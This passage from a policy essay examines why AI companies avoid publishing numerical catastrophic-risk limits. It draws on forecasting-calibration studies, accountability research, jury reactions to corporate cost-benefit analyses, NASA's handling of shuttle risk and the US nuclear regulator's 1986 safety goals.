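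The Canadian intelligence forecasts that Mandel and Barnes scored were far better. Fifteen analysts produced 1,514 of them between 2005 and 2011, and their average Brier score was 0.074. The score divides into three parts:

0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074

Someone who gave every event the same probability, equal to the share of all the events that happened, would have scored 0.240. The analysts improved on that by 0.182 by separating events that would happen from events that would not, but lost 0.016 because of imperfect calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of their forecasts, 94% were on the right side of 50%. The analysts were too cautious. When Mandel and Barnes made the forecasts more extreme, for instance by changing 75% to 90%, the typical calibration error fell from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. They tested this correction on the same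 forecasts they had fitted it to, so it might work less well on new ones.

The two studies differ in ways that could explain the gap. Friedman's officials answered 30 to 40 survey questions quickly and alone. The Canadians spent much longer on subjects they knew, chose many of their own predictions, and needed a manager's approval before publication. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found the same good calibration and excessive caution in a larger set of predictions.

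The Canadian project also shows how often vague wording makes predictions hard to score. The first study began with 2,315 straightforward predictions. Analysts had written 372 of them with words like "could" or "might", which were too vague to convert into a number. Another 381 had numbers but described the event so loosely that nobody could say clearly whether it had happened. About a third of the predictions therefore could not be scored cleanly, even though the office was trying to be precise. A numerical limit on "severe harm" would be similarly hard to check if nobody defined the harm.

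An AI company would probably prepare its estimates as carefully as the Canadian forecasters prepared theirs, but it would be judging its own product. Medical researchers do badly at a similar task. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, trial leaders gave an average probability of 72% that their own trials would close on time, but only 13% of the trials did. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.52. They would have scored 0.25 by answering 50% every time.

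Even researchers who judge other people's work can be too hopeful. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* reports an average score of 0.40 for forecasts about five attempts to repeat published experiments, all of which failed. The result may partly reflect an unlucky choice of experiments, since there were only five. Still, these studies give a good reason to have outsiders estimate an AI model's risk independently.

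### When a precise forecast looks wrong

Analysts also fear that they will lose more credibility if a precise forecast appears wrong than if a vague one does. But vague forecasts can damage trust too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount that Kennedy took this as encouragement and later resented his advisers for not stating their doubts more clearly.

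One such case proves little. In *War and Chance*, Friedman reviews the history of intelligence failures and argues that officials are blamed for ignoring uncertainty as often as for being specific. Heard, the CIA reviewer, is less convinced because presidents remember their own part in events favourably, which makes their complaints about bad advice weak evidence of what went wrong.

Participants in the 2017 experiment hedged less when they used percentages, the opposite of what we might expect if fear of criticism affected how people use numbers. But they were answering a survey and had little to lose, so the result is weak evidence of how an analyst would behave when their career depends on the answer.

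The lower the probability a forecaster gave an event, the more credibility they deserve to lose if it happens. A forecast of 30% may well have been right even if the event happens. But suppose a company puts the yearly risk of an accident at 1 in 10,000, and outsiders think it equally probable that the true figure is 1 in 100. If the accident happens that year, the odds become 100 to 1 in favour of the higher figure, and people would be right to stop trusting the company's estimate. A year without the accident would barely change the odds, and even a decade without one would not be enough to establish the company's credibility.

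### Events too rare to score

A few quiet years hardly help to confirm a very low risk, and a short formula shows how many it would take. Suppose that an event has the same unknown probability p each year and that the years are independent. The chance of n years without the event is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest value of p that is still reasonably compatible with such a record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

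(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 30 years without an incident, the yearly risk could still be as high as 1 in 10. Confirming a yearly limit of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years without an incident. The formula also works for trials other than years, some of which can be collected much faster.

| Event | One trial | Limit | Trials needed with no event |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attempt to get past a model's safeguards succeeds | One attempt | 1 in 100 | 300 |
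| An outsider steals a model from a company | One company for one year | 1 in 10 | 30 |
| A catastrophe | One year | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

A testing team could make 300 attempts in days, and 12 companies would accumulate 30 company-years in two and a half years. The 300 attempts and 30 company-years are minimums, because the trials are not fully independent. One new technique may defeat every company's safeguards at once. AI will have changed beyond recognition long before anyone has enough data on the catastrophe.

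Brier scores do not help with such rare events because they barely penalise large relative errors in forecasts for them. On average, forecasting f for an event whose true probability is p adds a penalty of (f − p)² compared with forecasting p. Forecasting 70% when the true probability is 60% adds 0.01. Forecasting 1 in 100 when the true probability is 1 in 10,000 adds only about 0.0001, even though the estimate is a hundred times too high. The tournament also could not show whether people can distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000, because about three quarters of its forecasts were multiples of five percentage points.

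The evidence therefore supports numbers best for frequent events that resolve soon, including some of the intermediate steps towards a catastrophe. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* notes that numbers, unlike words, can go into further calculations, which is how AI risk models combine such steps. This makes it important to score the steps. In Friedman's survey, statements that officials gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, each with an estimated chance of 10% once the one before has happened. The estimated risk is

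0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 1,000

If each step really has a 32% chance, the risk is about 1 in 30. A company could discover an error of that size in its estimates for the early steps, such as how often people try to misuse its model and how often its safeguards stop them, because it sees new cases all the time. It could not check the last step, from a successful attack to mass deaths, this way.

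## How does the prospect of blame change what organisations will state?

People who expect to answer for a judgement sometimes think about it more carefully, but sometimes they only try to make it harder to criticise. Their response depends on when they learn that they will be held accountable, to whom, and for what. Companies face a further risk, because mock jurors have punished a business more heavily when it had calculated whether a safety measure was worth its cost. None of these experiments involved AI companies, so they make fear of blame a plausible reason for leaving a number out of a policy but cannot show that it is the actual reason.

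### When accountability improves judgement

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on when having to justify their judgements makes people less biased, makes them more biased or has no effect. Psychologists have found all three outcomes. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. Accountability helps only when people respect the audience they will answer to, do not know its views, and do not feel pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

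These conditions give people a reason to look for flaws in their own thinking. If they knew what their audience wanted to hear, they could simply say it, and if they had already committed to a position, they would tend to spend their effort defending it.

The first problem also occurs among working professionals. For *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

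An AI company's risk report probably meets few of Tetlock's conditions. The company usually writes it about models it already uses or sells, knows that investors and customers want the risk to be low, and has earlier assurances to defend. Staff might be more self-critical if they estimated the risk before training a model, for outside reviewers whose opinions they did not know.

### Judging the method or the result

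People can be held accountable for how they reached a decision (process accountability) or for how it turned out (outcome accountability). Most laboratory studies favour process accountability. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) describes one of them, a 1996 experiment by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates in which participants judged other people's attitudes. Participants who expected an interview about their method gave better-calibrated probabilities than those who could earn a bonus for accuracy. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player, which adds pressure but no guidance.

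Patil and colleagues doubt that such results carry over to real organisations. Participants in most of these experiments did not know which methods their evaluators would approve of, so they had to think of a method they could defend to anyone. Employees usually do know, and can follow the approved method even if it is a poor one. An interview may also seem respectful in a way that a bonus does not, which could explain part of the benefit. The effect is not reliable even in the laboratory. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* reports an experiment that did not find it.

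A much longer experiment favoured outcome accountability. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, worked with 1,850 volunteers in the last year of the forecasting tournament that Friedman and colleagues also used. Over ten months the volunteers could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. All of them took a 90-minute course on forecasting. Chang and colleagues then randomly assigned them to one of three groups, which differed in how the researchers judged their work:

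- *Outcome:* forecasters received scores for accuracy alone, and could use any method they liked.
- *Process:* forecasters received a monthly score out of 100. Half came from habits that had gone with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from trained readers, who rated how useful the forecasters' explanations were and how well they applied the course.
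- *Hybrid:* forecasters received both scores, with equal weight.

The researchers averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages. They calculated each Brier score by adding up the squared errors for all the possible answers to a question. This makes the scores twice as large as the ones given earlier for yes-or-no events, so always answering 50% would score 0.5.

| Group | Brier score (lower is better) |
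|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 |
| Hybrid | 0.297 |
| Process | 0.330 |

The gap between the groups grew over time, which may be why it didn't appear in shorter experiments. Forecasters who were accountable only for results were free to experiment and had months to learn what worked. But the process group's explanations did more to improve other people's forecasts. The hybrid group shared knowledge better than the outcome group and forecast more accurately than the process group.

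Chang and colleagues could test only one version of each system, and a better process score might have closed the gap. They also report that accountable forecasters did much better than a group that received no feedback (0.28 against 0.41), but the two groups were not well matched.

Frontier safety frameworks rely almost entirely on process accountability. California and New York can penalise a company that fails to follow its own framework, and nobody can wait for a catastrophe to judge whether the framework worked. Outcome accountability is still possible for smaller predictions, such as how soon someone will get past a model's safeguards. The tournament suggests that, over several months, risk analysts scored on accuracy would make better estimates than analysts judged only on their methods. Judging them on their explanations as well might make their estimates slightly less accurate, but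 would help their colleagues learn from them.

Process accountability also rewards conformity. As Chang and colleagues point out, people who follow standard practice can say after a failure that they did all they could. Both state laws describe the existing frameworks as best practice, and none of the leading frameworks states a tolerated probability of catastrophe. If something goes wrong, a company that left the number out can therefore point to common practice, while one that included it would have to defend a choice its peers had not made.

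### Blame from both directions

Intelligence agencies get blamed both for missing threats and for raising false alarms. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, call this "accountability ping-pong". After the attacks of 11 September 2001, critics accused the American agencies of failing to connect pieces of evidence, and after the invasion of Iraq, of seeing connections that the evidence did not support. An agency can respond to each round of criticism by changing how readily it issues warnings, without getting any better at telling real threats from false ones.

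Suppose analysts give each foreign government a score for signs of instability. The scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for stable governments and 1.5 for unstable ones.

| | Unstable governments that get a warning | Stable governments that get a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Warn above 1.25 | 60% | 11% |
| Warn above 0.25 | 89% | 40% |
| Warn above 1.25, with better analysis (centres 2.5 apart) | 89% | 11% |

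An agency that has just missed a revolution can issue more warnings, but it will then face complaints about false alarms. Only better analysis can reduce both kinds of error, and developing it requires the agency to record how accurate its forecasts were, which gives critics more evidence of failure. Tetlock and Mellers suspect that agencies under this pressure will obscure their records instead, reasoning that it is "better to reduce than to increase the targets for the second-guessers."

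Vague wording helps forecasters avoid blame. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) notes that a warning that something "might happen" could mean a probability of 10% or 90%, depending on the context. A forecaster whose prediction fails can also say that the event nearly happened, or that it still will. Sherman Kent suspected his own colleagues of choosing phrases that absolved them of responsibility.

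AI companies, too, can expect blame for being either too cautious or not cautious enough. A company that underestimates a danger may contribute to a disaster, while one that holds back a model will look foolish if a rival releases a similar one without causing harm. Karnofsky worried that a company that paused too early would seem alarmist. Publishing both a risk limit and a risk estimate would give each set of critics something precise to attack.

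Tetlock and Mellers want political opponents to agree in advance on how to measure accuracy, and to judge how likely something is separately from which mistake would be worse. A company could similarly hold its forecasters responsible for the accuracy of their estimates and someone else responsible for the risk limit.

### Juries and risk analysis

In 1972, another car hit a Ford Pinto from behind on a California freeway. The Pinto caught fire, killing the driver and badly burning a 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. A jury ordered Ford to pay $125 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant on top of compensating the victims. The amount later came down to $3.5 million.

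The plaintiffs' lawyers emphasised a Ford document that compared the cost of a safer fuel system, $137.5 million, with benefits of $49.6 million. It valued each death from burns at $200,000. The document made Ford look callous, although Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, points out that Ford wrote it in response to an expected regulation, and that it dealt with cars that rolled over, not cars hit from behind.

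General Motors (GM) had a similar experience in 1999, when a jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages to six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. A GM engineer's memo had valued preventing such fires at $2.20 per new car, while moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59. One juror said afterwards, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them."

The companies' calculations were also wrong. They based the value of a life on what courts award to bereaved families, which mostly replaces lost income. Economists use a much higher value, derived from the payment people will accept to run a small risk of death. With that value, Viscusi calculates that moving GM's fuel tank would have been worth about $77 a car, so a sound analysis would have favoured moving it. The jury may have disliked the calculation itself, but GM had also made the wrong decision.

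To separate these possibilities, Viscusi asked almost 500 people eligible for jury service to judge a fictional carmaker in *Corporate risk analysis*. Its cars had an electrical fault. A safer design would have cost $40 million and prevented ten expected deaths, or $4 million per life. The company had kept the old design and had already paid compensation. Participants decided whether it should also pay punitive damages, and how much. A follow-up tested two more versions of the story.

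| What the company had done | In favour of punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis; it thought the risk was not significant | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis that valued a life at $800,000, as courts did | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis that used the government's higher value of a life | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by a staff engineer that the company ignored (follow-up) | 89% | $3 million |
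| Analysis, with an explanation of how similar studies had made other features safer (follow-up) | 76% | $1 million |

The company that followed the government's method paid the most. Viscusi attributes this to jurors wanting a penalty larger than the value the company already put on a life, so a higher value led to a larger award.

The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Feigenson (2003), in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, reviewed the book that includes this experiment. He notes that the geometric mean award, an average that gives less weight to extreme awards, was only about one and a half times as high when the company had done an analysis. The difference fell just short of statistical significance. Feigenson also gives the government's value of a life as $4 million, while Viscusi's later article gives $3 million. At $4 million, the safer design would just have been worth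 its cost, which makes the company's refusal to adopt it harder to defend.

The research was partly funded by the oil company ExxonMobil, which has an interest in smaller punitive awards. Other legal scholars criticised the wider programme, including Vidmar, who accused it of "Avoidance, Error and Overreaching" in the subtitle of *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*. Participants also decided alone after reading a short summary, without hearing from lawyers or other jurors, and real awards could be larger because of this difference. In another experiment in the book, more than 500 six-person mock juries discussed cases, and 83% of their awards were above the median amount their members had favoured beforehand.

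In the experiment, 85% of participants still wanted to punish the company when it had done no analysis, so having no analysis gave it little protection. The company fared no worse when it had done an analysis and explained it. A company that fears a jury therefore has a reason to explain its risk estimates well, and less reason to avoid making them.

### Why the calculation offends people

Tetlock uses the term "taboo trade-off" for exchanging something people consider sacred, such as a life, for something ordinary, such as money. In experiments he and his colleagues published in 2000, participants read about a hospital administrator who had to choose between paying for an operation to save a boy's life and spending the money on other needs. They thought less of the administrator if he deliberated at length, even if he then chose to save the boy. When he had to choose between the lives of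 two boys, they thought better of him for deliberating at length.

This could explain why a careful analysis did not help a carmaker. Viscusi also suggests hindsight as an explanation. After an accident, jurors may compare a few dollars per car with a particular dead person and forget how improbable that death was beforehand. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, thinks that comparison would be unfair but points out that Viscusi did not test for it, because every participant knew about the deaths and only the company's reasoning varied. MacCoun suggests instead that ordinary ideas of justice may conflict with cost-benefit analysis. If so, jurors are expressing a value rather than making an error, and teaching them about probability would not change their minds.

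People seem to find small chances of large losses the hardest risks to judge calmly. In Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, mock jurors made particularly large mistakes in such cases, and judges did somewhat better. According to Feigenson, participants paid too little attention to how improbable an accident was when the possible loss was large. Nearly a tenth of them said, in effect, that no price was too high for halving a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of dying on the road. A 1 in 10,000 chance of an AI catastrophe would also be a small chance of a large loss.

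Even if an AI company's risk threshold doesn't mention money, readers know that the company earns money from its models and will probably see the threshold as putting a price on lives. If Tetlock's results apply, people would object less to a limit that weighed lives against lives, for instance by comparing the deaths a model might cause with the deaths its medical research might prevent. The company would then have to estimate those benefits too.

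### A risk limit in court

The leading AI companies have given courts no such limit to interpret, but the ordinary law of negligence gives some idea of how judges might approach one. American judges often use a formula from a 1947 case, under which a defendant is negligent if it failed to take a precaution whose cost B was less than the probability P of the accident times the loss L:

B < P × L

Take the company invented earlier, whose limit was a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people, and suppose its own estimate of the risk is exactly at the limit. The US Department of Transportation valued a life at $9.1 million when Viscusi wrote in 2015. The expected loss is

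1/10,000 × 1,000 × $9.1 million = $910,000 a year

The company was negligent if a filter costing $500,000 a year would have removed the risk, even though the company kept to its limit. If the filter cost $5 million, the company's estimate of the risk would help its defence. An honest estimate can therefore help either side, but a company without one has less evidence that it acted reasonably.

A jury might not reason like that. The plaintiffs' lawyers would say that the company had decided in advance to gamble with 1,000 lives, and newspapers would probably say the same well before any trial. A company that had exceeded its own limit would be in a worse position, because its documents would show that it knew it had done so.

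Fear of damages explains silence about smaller disasters better than silence about the largest ones. At $9.1 million per death, damages for 1,000 deaths would be $9.1 billion, which a very large company might survive. Damages for a million deaths would be $9.1 trillion, which no company could pay, so a harsher jury would make little difference.

Some companies have restricted words as well as numbers. One GM memo told staff to avoid words such as "defect", "dangerous", "safety" and "catastrophic" in reports. GM officials classed a faulty ignition switch, which could cut the engine and disable the airbags, as a convenience issue. GM later linked the switch to 13 deaths. In 2007 the company had estimated that a recall would cost $100 million, but Viscusi found no sign that anyone had estimated the lives at stake. Valued at $9.1 million each, the 13 deaths alone come to $118 million. If anyone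 had foreseen them, even a crude calculation would have favoured the recall, which GM put off until 2014.

Viscusi thinks the verdicts of earlier decades probably taught GM to avoid such analysis, but he admits that nobody knows. NASA also avoided probabilities for years, though it had no jury to fear. And unlike GM, AI companies use the word "catastrophic" freely in their frameworks. If they mainly feared what lawyers might find in their documents, they would be unlikely to publish lists of ways their products could kill thousands of people.

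Viscusi's remedy is a legal safe harbour for companies that follow the government's method for analysing regulations and use the value it assigns to a life. If a safety feature had failed the cost-benefit test, the company could use its analysis in its defence. Plaintiffs could not bring up the analysis on their own. AI companies would first need an official method for catastrophic risk, and governments have not yet agreed on one.

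### When distrust produces numbers

Organisations can also turn to numbers because outsiders distrust them. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials and experts adopt strict quantitative rules when powerful outsiders do not trust their judgement. One of his main examples is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and other water projects. When railways, electric utilities and rival agencies fought its plans, the Corps defended itself with increasingly formal cost-benefit calculations. French state engineers also used calculations, but their high status let them keep more discretion.

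Porter also describes experts who resisted precise public rules. When a parliamentary committee in 1853 wanted such rules for telling whether a British life insurer was sound, leading actuaries replied that nothing could replace an experienced actuary's judgement. They objected to rules that would let outsiders judge an insurer's soundness, not to numbers in general, since they worked with probabilities for a living.

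Patil and colleagues describe a similar pattern in modern politics, where people tend to favour strict accountability for results when they distrust a group and accountability for methods when they trust it. Plenty of people distrust AI companies, so on this evidence the companies ought to face strong demands for numbers. But most of their critics have nothing to withhold, whereas Congress could refuse Porter's engineers the money they needed. Regulators have so far accepted wording without numbers. Where legislators did write numbers into a law, the companies used them, as OpenAI did with California's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion.

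In *The Blame Game* (2011), the political scientist Christopher Hood sorts the ways officials avoid blame into three groups. Officials can argue about what happened, pass responsibility to someone else, or choose procedures that leave them less exposed, such as following a protocol instead of using their own judgement.

A numerical limit set by a regulator offers the last two kinds of protection. After an accident, the company can say that it kept to the limit and that someone else chose it. A limit the company chose itself offers much less protection, because critics can attack the choice. Hood's account therefore predicts that companies will avoid setting their own limits but may come to welcome official ones, particularly once courts or legislators start to second-guess their decisions. They would still have to be able to afford to comply. New York's companies opposed a ban on "unreasonable"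 risk even though the legislature would have taken responsibility for it.

### Blame avoidance or honest doubt?

A company that fears blame will write a vague policy, and so will one that doubts it can measure the risk. Vagueness alone therefore cannot show which reason a company had, though other evidence could.

| Observation | If the company doubts its measurements | If the company fears blame |
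|---|---|---|
| Private estimates of catastrophic risk | Staff make none, or give them little weight | Staff rely on them, but the company publishes only words |
| Numbers that carry no penalty | No more common than other numbers that are equally uncertain | Much more common |
| Limits on things that are easy to measure | The company publishes them | The company avoids them |
| Confidential reports to a regulator | Words, as in public | Numbers |
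| A new safe harbour for risk estimates | Little changes | Numbers start to appear |

Honest doubt about whether risk can be measured reliably is widespread. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed agreed that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking, and only about a fifth of them worked in the private sector. Anthropic dropped its sixfold safety buffer after admitting that it could not measure one. It also published its own failures to comply with its policy, which a company preoccupied with avoiding blame would probably have kept quiet about.

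However, doubt about measurement is a poor explanation for some omissions. OpenAI published how often its model Astra refused requests for help with cyberattacks, but not what rate would have been too low. The company could measure the rate, so something else must have kept it from stating a limit. Outside researchers have published estimates of catastrophic risk with ranges as wide as 200-fold, although they had less information than the companies, and they had less to lose if the estimates proved wrong.

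The evidence on private estimates is ambiguous. OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm, but it may do so in words rather than numbers. Anthropic redacted forecasts for its future models from its Risk Report, possibly to keep them from competitors. It did announce that it had crossed its numerical threshold for faster AI progress, a crossing that carried light consequences. A company that feared blame would behave this way, but so would one that merely wanted to stay free to release its models.

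The third motive, wanting to keep a decision open, is easy to confuse with the other two, but someone can have it without minding criticism or doubting the estimate. A legal safe harbour would help to tell the motives apart. With that protection, a company that had feared lawsuits would probably start to publish estimates, and perhaps a limit. A company that wanted to keep its options open might publish estimates too, but would still refuse any limit that could stop a release.

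Uncertainty about the number seems enough to explain why companies do not publish a probability of catastrophe. When they withhold simpler quantities that they already measure, the reason is more likely to be fear of blame or a wish to stay free to make their own decisions. The EU's AI Office could test this soon, because it receives unredacted frameworks and reports from the companies that signed the Code of Practice. It could report how many of them omit numerical estimates of catastrophic risk from their public versions, without revealing any company's figures.

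## How did other hazardous industries come to use numerical limits?

The US nuclear regulator adopted numerical safety goals in 1986, although it considered estimates of reactor risk too uncertain to use in deciding whether a particular plant could run. During the Apollo programme of the 1960s, by contrast, NASA stopped estimating the probability of disaster. It resumed only after the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, killing its crew. Like AI companies, both organisations had to judge the risk of accidents that were too rare to estimate from past frequency. But an outside body set the nuclear industry's limits, while NASA assessed its own spacecraft.

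### Why NASA stopped estimating

Early in Apollo, the team planning the Moon missions calculated that 30 astronauts would die before three came home safely, even if everything worked at least as well as it ever had. The NASA engineer Harry Jones writes in *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering* (2019) that NASA's administrator thought such figures "could do irreparable harm" if the public saw them, and that NASA cancelled the work. In its guide to risk assessment, NASA gives a similar account, but calls it "legend" and attributes the decision to disappointment with the result. NASA's reasons for giving up the estimates are therefore less clear than the fact that it did so.

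NASA relied instead on failure modes and effects analysis, which lists how each component might fail and what would happen next. The list does not give the probability of losing the spacecraft. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) point out that it can also mislead engineers about priorities. A part whose failure would be fatal but that rarely fails may matter less than a set of back-up parts that fail often and tend to fail together.

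Apollo landed six crews on the Moon without losing anyone in space, although a fire on the launch pad had killed three astronauts. Jones thinks the grim forecast helped, because it made people at every level obsessive about safety. NASA drew the opposite lesson. The head of reliability and safety for Apollo decided that "Statistics don't count for anything" and that careful design was what reduced risk. Six landings were too few to show this, because even if each had carried a 1 in 10 chance of killing the crew, there would still have been a 53% chance that all six would succeed.

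### The managers' 1 in 100,000

A contractor studying the shuttle's risks for NASA found that solid-fuel boosters like the shuttle's had failed about once in 40 flights. The study's NASA sponsor replaced this figure with an assumed failure rate of 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000. Air Force reviewers found no quantitative justification for the change and thought the record suggested about 1 in 100.

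After the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986) that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and management gave the lowest. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one. Estimates for the main engines varied almost as much.

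| Source | Chance that the main engines fail |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Rocketdyne's engineers, who were judging their own product, agreed more with NASA's managers than with the engineers at Marshall.

NASA officials had argued that crewed flight called for "engineering judgment" rather than "numerical probability usage". Feynman asked why, in that case, the managers' judgement differed so much from the engineers'. He suggested that managers either wanted to reassure the government and keep its funding, or sincerely believed their figure because they hardly communicated with their staff.

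The space shuttle eventually flew 135 times, and two of those flights ended in the loss of the shuttle. If the risk of loss had been 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of at least two losses would have been 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been less than one in a million.

### How NASA relaxed its own limits

NASA had numerical limits on individual parts, and Feynman describes how it loosened one. Under the original rule, borrowed from civil aviation, NASA could certify an engine for a given running time only if two samples each ran for twice that time without failure. NASA later applied the rule to components instead of whole engines. Then cracks appeared in the turbine blades of a fuel pump, in one case after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power.

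With a safety factor of two, the limit for the blades should have been about 690 seconds. NASA set it at 1,375 seconds, the shortest running time at which it had seen a crack. About two thirds of the blade sets that ran longer than this had cracked, and later tests found cracks at 1,150 seconds. NASA also redefined failure as a broken blade rather than a cracked one, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

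Feynman blamed the launch schedule. When engineers could not meet the original criteria in time, officials changed them, often with arguments that sounded logical. They reasoned similarly about the rubber seals whose failure destroyed Challenger. The design allowed for no erosion, but hot gas had eroded the seals on earlier flights by up to a third of their radius. Because a seal failed in tests only when cut a full radius deep, officials claimed "a safety factor of three".

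The shuttle's flight software avoided this drift. A separate team tested every new version the way a sceptical customer would, and treated any error it found as very serious. It had found only about six. Feynman considered this system excellent, though some managers wanted to cut the testing to save money. NASA seems to have kept to its limits best where the people checking the work had no reason to want it to pass.

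### After Challenger

NASA restored risk analysis after the accident, and its estimates settled at roughly 1 in 100 per flight. NASA's policy is now to use both qualitative and quantitative techniques, but it describes them as support for decisions rather than as limits on risk.

The shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry in 2003, even though NASA had improved its risk estimates by then. NASA had placed the crew beside the fuel tanks instead of above them, given them no means of escape and protected the shuttle with fragile tiles. By the time it had realistic estimates, these features were too expensive to change. NASA's newer rocket and capsule look much more like Apollo's, and Jones credits this partly to risk analysis.

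Jones calls NASA's decision to abandon risk analysis in the 1960s the ultimate cause of both shuttle disasters. That probably overstates its role. A contractor's risk estimate of 1 in 40 was available during the shuttle programme, but an official replaced it. The people who needed the programme to survive might also have overruled an earlier estimate of the whole shuttle's risk, because they had the power to do so.

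### The first study of reactor risk

For their first two decades, American nuclear regulators had no overall estimate of risk. The law required "adequate protection" of the public but did not define it, so regulators assumed severe accidents would happen and required designs that could withstand them. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors, began to calculate how likely such accidents were. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, a commission official named Hanauer wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

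The Reactor Safety Study, published in 1975, combined two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree works backwards from one system's failure to the components that could have caused it. Engineers then fill in failure rates and multiply along the branches.

Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, and the emergency cooling fails one time in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, the chance of both is 1 in a million a year. But suppose one pipe break in 100 is the work of an earthquake that also disables the cooling. This adds

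1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 100,000 a year

or ten times as much as the independent failures. Engineers call this a common cause failure, and it is easy to underestimate.

The study's publicity presented its results with far more certainty than its method justified. According to a press release, someone living near a plant had a one in five billion chance each year of dying in a reactor accident. After a congressman complained, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over from the Atomic Energy Commission, appointed seven reviewers.

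Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method as sound but could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. They were certain only that the error ranges were too narrow, and could not say by how much. The data were often inadequate, the statistics were poor, and nobody knew how to quantify common cause failures or the ability of operators to improvise. The study's staff had defended their approach by showing that 50 predicted failure rates were within a factor of four of the observed ones. The reviewers replied that these predictions were for simple devices such as meters and switches.

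Supporters of the study agreed that it was overconfident. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the average estimate was probably 12 times too pessimistic, but that its error bars were 13 times too small.

In January 1979 the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), told Congress that the Commission no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. He added that the Commission supported wider use of the study's method. Its staff could use the method to compare designs or rank types of accident, but could not base a regulatory decision mainly on the study's probabilities.

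Risk estimates can be far off and still rank the risks correctly, for example if they are all ten times too low. The study had ranked small leaks and human error among the important dangers, and Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and rules did not reflect this. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water through a stuck valve, operators misread what was happening, and part of the core melted.

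### Goals before reliable estimates

Seven weeks after the accident, the NRC's independent safety advisers recommended numerical goals. They admitted that engineering judgement would often be the main basis for a decision, but thought numbers would give that judgement a yardstick. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* traces what followed: a trial proposal in 1980, two public workshops, a draft for comment, a two-year trial from 1983 and a final policy in August 1986. The policy has two numerical objectives:

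- For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

If other accidents kill 5 in 10,000 people a year, for example, the first objective allows an extra 5 in 10 million. The NRC reasoned that such a small increase would give people living near a plant no special cause for concern.

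The nuclear industry was more open to numerical limits than AI companies have been. In 1981 its trade group, the Atomic Industrial Forum, proposed its own, including a limit of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year on the probability of serious core damage. But it did not want the numbers to become a licensing condition for individual plants. Numerical goals could also protect companies from open-ended demands for safety improvements. Under the 1983 version of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goals, once a plant met all the objectives, the commission's staff were to stop analysing whether further improvements were worth their cost.

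The order of events weakens the argument that AI risk estimates must become reliable before anyone sets a limit. The regulator disowned its only estimate of overall risk, and its advisers asked for numerical goals four months later. In 1990 the Commission still considered the results too uncertain to use as licensing standards, but it kept the goals.

Regulators did not have to rely on those goals alone, because plants already had to have strong containment buildings, back-up systems and emergency plans, whatever the estimates showed. Nuclear history therefore supports setting a numerical goal early and keeping other safeguards alongside it. Koessler and colleagues recommend a similar role for AI risk thresholds, which would inform decisions without determining them.

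### What the nuclear goals do

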